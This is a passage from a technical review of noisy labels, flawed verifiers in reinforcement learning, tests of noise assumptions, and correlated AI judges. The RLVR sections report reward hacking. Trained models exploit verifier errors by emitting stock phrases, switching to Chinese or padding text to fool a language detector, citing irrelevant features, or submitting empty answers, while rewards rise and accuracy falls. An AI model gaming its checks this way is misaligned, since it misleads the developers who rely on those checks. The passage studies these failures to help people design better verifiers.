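Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. In the first example, the model repeated the prompt and gave no answer. Rarer phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear before the model could learn to exploit them. Phrases with a positive advantage became common along with correct reasoning, then led to a plateau.

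A phrase's effect also depended on how reliably it earned a reward. When the programming language triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen3-1.7B got worse at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses a perfect verifier's rewards and does not depend on how often the error occurs. J explains it better. Among answers with the rewarded word, J rises from 0 to 0.2 to 0.5 as the error rate falls from 100% to 80% to 50%, so at the two lower rates a correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one.

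To calculate conditional advantage, a developer has to know which phrase triggers the error and needs correct marks for a sample of answers. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining a known error than for finding an unknown one.

### Smaller errors with worse effects

Egashira and colleagues tested whether a verifier with fewer false positives is safer. They halved the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This lowered the false-positive rate at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B.

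This is probably because a one-sided range encourages a consistent bias. If the correct answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that makes small errors gets the most reward when its answers center on 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the same model gets the most reward when its answers center on about 105, which is wrong.

Very frequent false negatives did less damage. In one test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, so it initially rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can get around a verifier in this way only if some correct answers still earn a reward. If a verifier rejected every answer in a whole subject, the model would receive no learning signal there.

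### Mixing in a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier in one of every ten steps was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but it only slightly slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier in every second step.

In most cases, the model kept producing the rewarded pattern but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so the training steps that used it had no effect, and the model learned only from the correct verifier. The method therefore limits the harm without removing the behaviour. It also needs a correct verifier for up to half of all training steps, and many tasks don't have one.

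### Exploitation of real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues used artificial errors, but models also learn to exploit errors in real verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model acting as the verifier too readily accepted answers that only seemed to begin a line of reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of a single stock phrase. In another study, accuracy collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the verifier accepted empty answers. Training that verifier to reject known tricks prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

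False positives do not always lead to exploitation. The reward during training was 8.4 points higher with incomplete tests for short programs, but accuracy on other tests hardly changed and the errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Real false negatives also had a modest effect. Using a second model to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

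### The dispute over noisy rewards

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) challenged the claim that RLVR tolerates errors well. An earlier study had used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key and found only a small loss of accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked this dataset and found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

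They removed these cases and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers. The model's accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other tests than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer but accepts one wrong answer, so J is negative. The wrong keys here were especially harmful because they were mistakes the model already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and it became more confident in its own mistakes.

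Using random numbers as answer keys did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The J formula predicts almost no change in accuracy, because answers rarely match a random number and J is therefore close to zero. But the formula assumes very large groups. In a group of 16, a single chance match receives an advantage of 3.9, and such rare but large updates may have destabilised training.

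Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors, using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals.

Zhu and Kang found that a correction for noisy rewards did not reliably help on either kind of data, even when they gave it the true error rates for the artificial errors. Like the loss correction for labels, the method assumes that errors depend only on the class, but errors from a wrong answer key depend on the question.

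Gupta and Joshi resolve the dispute by distinguishing random flips from wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes. That distinction seems right, but the disputed results are also closer to each other than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% of keys wrong, the improved algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested were 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary training on correct keys. Lv and colleagues emphasised the model's gain over its starting score, while Zhu and Kang emphasised its shortfall against training on correct data. Both losses are far smaller than the collapse from 85.6% to 0.6% that an exploitable error can cause.

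### When the reward hides the failure

A rising reward does not prove that a model is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that it accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that the model's true accuracy is a(1 − h). Accuracy falls while the reward rises if

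a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a) > 0.

For example, if the share of answers the checker accepts (a) rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong (h) rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward rises by 10 points but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%. The decline can reinforce itself, because wrong answers have more influence on the next update when they make up more of the accepted ones.

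Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone, even if the record includes every question, answer, reward and change to the model. The verifier gives the same rewards whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong, so different sets of correct labels can produce the same data, as with the X-ray archives. Therefore, no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers.

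The proof does not apply to someone who independently knows which answers are correct. In experiments that included a language model, Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust training. This reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

### Checking the verifier before training

Egashira and colleagues concluded that a verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues looked for a better predictor in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026). They trained models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Only 124,416 requests were possible, so a program could work out exactly which features had determined each decision and calculate the true quality of any explanation.

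Before training, the researchers gave flawed verifiers prepared explanations of known quality. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether it rated explanations too highly or too harshly on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the flawed rewards and scored its explanations with the exact program.

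Before this training, the model's explanations had a true score of 0.731. Training with exact rewards raised it to 0.871. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. Its selection error was 0.208, and it rated explanations too highly. As the model learned to cite more and more features, its score from the verifier reached 0.940, but its true score fell to 0.667.

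Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Its selection error was 0.504, about the same as guessing. Nearly every answer soon passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect, and the true score ended at 0.714. Random errors in reading the cited features weakened learning without causing exploitation. A verifier that confused closely related features did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

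Selection error, the direction of the verifier's bias, and how quickly all answers passed in a short trial together predicted which kind of failure would occur. The same kinds of failure appeared with other models and training setups, but the amount of damage varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not predict it. The check also depended on the prepared explanations, some of which contained irrelevant features. A developer who had not thought of using irrelevant features as a trick might have left out those examples, and the verifier would then have seemed safer than it was.

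## Tests of whether errors fit the assumptions

A guarantee applies only if its assumptions hold, and noisy labels alone often cannot show whether they do. Suppose 40% of the labels in one region of the data are "positive". If every example there is actually negative, 40% of the labels are wrong, the errors satisfy the Massart condition, and a learner that predicts the most common label is right. If every example is actually positive, 60% of the labels are wrong, the errors violate the condition, and the same learner is wrong throughout the region. The noisy data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which is true without outside information.

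Knowing that the errors depend only on the class is not generally enough to learn the best classifier. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, considered a learner that is given the frequency of each class but not the flip rates. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease and 20% of the labels are positive. The labels may all be correct, or they may come from a test that misses 40% of cases and gives false positives for 10% of healthy patients, since that test would also produce 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% positive labels. If a patient's label is positive with probability 40%, the patient is probably healthy under the first explanation, but has a (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 60% chance of disease under the second. Both explanations fit the data as long as every patient's probability of a positive label lies between 10% and 60%.

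Bakshi and Maity proved that with two classes, the noisy data determine the best classifier only if the classes are equally common and the two flip rates add up to less than 1. The best classifier then predicts "positive" wherever the noisy probability is above the overall share of positive labels, whatever the flip rates are. The user has to know from another source that the classes are equally common. With three or more classes, the noisy data never determine the best classifier. When those classes are equally common, the proof uses an alternative explanation of the data in which three classes swap names. A user who knows that most labels in each class are right could rule out that explanation.

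### Estimating a random flip rate

Angluin and Laird's theorem on random flips requires an upper bound on the flip rate. Diochnos explains how to find one from the noisy data, assuming that the errors are random and that the learner's set of classifiers contains the correct rule. That rule then has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, and its disagreement rate equals the flip rate. The procedure tries the bounds 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, with a larger new sample each time. It stops when the lowest disagreement rate is far enough below the current bound. For the 101 radar cut-offs and a 5% chance of failure, the first three rounds are:

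| Bound on the flip rate | Examples needed | Stop if the lowest disagreement is below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 288 | 12.5% |
| 37.5% | 1,241 | 31.25% |
| 43.75% | 5,317 | 40.6% |

If the true flip rate is 20%, the procedure will probably stop in round two and return a safe but loose bound of 37.5%. With that bound, the theorem requires about 106,000 examples to learn the cut-off, compared with 18,500 for a bound of 20%.

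The procedure does not detect systematic errors. When the radar operator mistook the 20 weakest vessels for buoys, a cut-off at 70 fitted every label, so the lowest disagreement was zero and the procedure stopped at once with an upper bound of 25%. That bound is correct, since the error rate is 20%, but ERM still chooses the wrong cut-off. The estimate can also be too high if no classifier in the set is correct. With 10% random flips and a best classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases, the lowest disagreement is 18%.

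### Examples with a known probability

Sometimes an expert knows the true probability of the positive class for certain examples, which researchers call anchor points. If the flip rates are α for positives and β for negatives, the noisy labels at these points reveal them:

| True probability of "positive" | Probability that the noisy label is positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − α |
| 1/2 | (1 − α + β) / 2 |
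| 0 | β |

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of whether the two flip rates are equal. It uses anchor points for which an expert cannot favour either class. If the flip rates are equal, the probability that the noisy label is positive at these points is one half. If the labels come from a diagnostic test that misses 40% of cases and gives no false positives, the probability is 30%. The method fits a logistic regression to the noisy labels and checks whether its prediction at the anchor points differs from one half by more than chance would explain. Larger training sets and more anchor points make a difference easier to detect.

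Poyiadzi and colleagues assume that logistic regression is the right type of model and that errors do not depend on the features. If errors do depend on them, an anchor point is informative only about similar examples. In the first X-ray archive, an image from an ordinary machine that certainly showed pneumonia would give a flip rate of 10%, but the rate on the new machine was 60%.

### Repeated labels

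Several labels for the same example can show how often annotators err, if their errors are independent. Suppose three annotators label each example in the earlier region where 40% of the labels are positive.

| Explanation | Chance that all three agree |
|---|---|
| 40% of examples are positive and every label is correct | 100% |
| All examples are negative and 40% of labels are wrong | 28% |
| All examples are positive and 60% of labels are wrong | 28% |

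Disagreement between annotators rules out the explanation that involves no errors, but does not distinguish between the other two. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an example's transition matrix, with "informative" meaning that the matrix is invertible. The matrices for flip rates of 40% and 60% are both invertible, so a user must also assume that annotators are right more often than wrong. For two classes, this is the Massart condition, the assumption in doubt.

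Shared errors are harder to detect because they make annotators agree. If an artefact on the new machine's scans misleads all three annotators in the same way, their labels match as they would if all three were correct. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a related limit for images with several labels, such as "fish" and "water". Three noisy labels are not enough to identify the flip rates of one of them if the other two remain dependent given its true value.

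### The number of trusted labels

Testing with a trusted sample requires fewer assumptions. If every example in the region has the same correct label, one trusted label is enough to decide between the two explanations. Most regions contain both classes, so the user has to compare trusted labels with noisy ones and count the errors.

To tell a flip rate of 40% from one of 60%, the user can check k examples and see whether more than half of their noisy labels are wrong. This gives the right answer if the observed share is within ξ = 0.1 of the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos uses throughout, bounds the chance of a larger deviation by

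2e^(−2kξ²).

This falls to 5% at k = 185. The inequality is conservative, and a direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that about 70 trusted labels are enough.

If the region holds 1% of all cases, the method of sampling makes a large difference:

| Task | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| Check one known region, sampling only from it | about 70 |
| Check the same region, sampling at random from all cases | about 7,000 |
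| Check 100 such regions, with a 5% chance of any mistake | about 26,000 |

Targeted sampling saves 99% of the work, but the user must already suspect the right region. A hospital might think to check a new machine separately, but not patients with a certain implant. The test also needs many more labels when the flip rate is closer to one half. Distinguishing a flip rate of 49% from one of 51% takes about 6,800 trusted labels within the region.

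The trusted labels must also come from a method that does not share the error, like the blood tests that exposed the errors of pulse oximeters. Developers can train on trusted labels directly, as in the experiments that mixed a correct verifier into reinforcement learning, but measuring a flip rate requires only a sample of them.

### Testable learning

An ordinary theorem promises nothing when its assumptions fail, and the user gets no warning. A testable learner instead either returns a classifier with a guarantee or reports that the data do not fit the assumptions. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

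- Whenever it returns a classifier, that classifier disagrees with at most a share OPT + ε of the labels, where OPT is the lowest disagreement rate of any classifier in the set. This must hold for data from any distribution.
- If the data satisfy the assumptions, it returns a classifier.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced this framework in 2023 for assumptions about the features. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended it to assumptions about the errors and gave the framework's first efficient algorithm for Massart noise. The algorithm learns linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin and assumes Gaussian features.

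The algorithm checks whether any other linear classifier fits the labels better than its own candidate. It cannot measure the flip rate at each point, because no point appears twice in the data. The candidate and another classifier differ only on the examples between their boundaries. Suppose the candidate disagrees with 40% of all labels and 10% of the examples lie between the boundaries. If the flips are random, the candidate also disagrees with about 40% of the labels there, which is 4% of the data. Switching to the other classifier would remove these disagreements but create new ones on the other 6%, so the candidate fits better.

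There are too many alternative classifiers to check one by one, so the algorithm cuts the data into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary. In each strip, it multiplies small groups of features together and compares the average products with those expected for Gaussian data. Goel and colleagues proved that if the averages match closely, the region between the candidate's boundary and any other classifier's contains close to the expected share of examples.

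Under Massart noise, the disagreements need not be spread evenly. Massart noise is equivalent to flipping labels at random at the maximum rate, then letting an adversary cancel some of the flips. Cancelling flips cannot add disagreements anywhere, so the algorithm only has to check that no area contains too many. If the area with 10% of the examples contained 20% of the candidate's disagreements, 8% of the data would agree with the other classifier and only 2% with the candidate, so the algorithm could not guarantee its candidate.

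The running time of this algorithm is about (d/ε) to a power that grows as the maximum flip rate η approaches one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, from 2026, also covers boundaries that do not pass through the origin. Apart from a polynomial in 1/ε, the number of examples it needs is d to a power that grows roughly as

1/(1 − 2η)² × a power of log(1/γ),

where γ is the share of the rarer class. Raising η from 20% to 40% increases the first factor from 2.8 to 25. The paper also proves that testable statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this dependence on η, even when the classes are almost equally common. Learning without the test is cheaper.

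Ordinary and testable learning differ most in difficulty when every label is a coin toss. Ordinary learning is then trivial because all classifiers do equally well. But a testable learner must also rule out a faint pattern in the labels, and Goel and colleagues showed that the complexity of doing so with statistical-query algorithms grows as d to a power of order 1/ε².

When a testable learner returns a classifier, its guarantee applies to the observed labels, not the true ones. Suppose that linear classifier A is correct and that classifier B gives different answers on 10% of cases. On those cases 60% of the labels are wrong, and on all others 40% are. The data have the same distribution as if B were correct and a random 40% of all labels were wrong. With Gaussian features, the algorithm will therefore almost certainly return B or something close to it. The guarantee will be valid, but the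 classifier's risk on the true labels will be about 10%.

Real features are rarely Gaussian, so the algorithm would probably report failure on most real datasets. When it returns a classifier, the user can skip the much slower algorithms designed for adversarial errors.

### A test for feature-dependent errors

Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' labeling errors in CIFAR-10N depend only on an image's true class. They used a network trained on the correct labels to divide each class into five clusters of similar images. In each cluster, they counted how often workers had chosen each of the ten classes. If errors depended only on the true class, these frequencies would be the same in all five clusters of a class, apart from chance variation.

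To measure chance variation, the researchers generated synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. In each of the 50 clusters, they measured how far the human label frequencies were from the synthetic ones, and how far two synthetic versions were from each other. After ten repetitions with slightly altered images, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This probability may overstate the evidence, because all ten repetitions used the same human labels. But the clusters also differed visibly, and the human errors reduced the accuracy of standard training more than class-dependent errors did. According to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a test on the clothing dataset Clothing1M also showed that the errors depend on the features.

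Wei and colleagues' test requires the correct label of every image, so a user who has only noisy labels cannot run it. The test also doesn't measure how harmful the errors are. In a large enough dataset, flip rates that vary between 5% and 10% would fail the test, even though the correct label would still be the most likely one for every image.

### Agreement between AI judges

Developers often ask several language models to judge the same answer and treat agreement as evidence that the judgement is correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

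If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ, then k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

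Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, since the models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Other ways of combining votes did not solve it either. One standard method assumes that judges err independently and estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It was right on 70.7% of items, fewer than a simple majority vote. Kohli also estimated that ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, but this comparison misses mistakes that most people share, because the majority's answer counts as correct.

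Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than theirs (91.5% compared with 93.3%). The effective number of votes therefore indicates how far to trust agreement between judges, but it does not predict their accuracy.

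Counting correlated votes as independent can also create false findings. Hossain and colleagues used the votes of ten weaker judges to compare better answers with worse ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair of answers once did not. Repeated checks by a single verifier have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question. By the formula above, those eight checks are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of the correlation.

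A low average correlation does not guarantee reliable majority decisions either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small trusted sample to choose a voting method. In their tests on eight other datasets, this procedure always selected a simple majority vote.

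Both studies needed correct answers to calculate the correlations, because judges who share a mistake agree as much as judges who are all correct. Kohli's estimate became stable after about 200 items, so a modest trusted sample can show the average dependence among a panel's errors. But if a region holds 1% of cases, a random sample of 200 would contain about two items from it.
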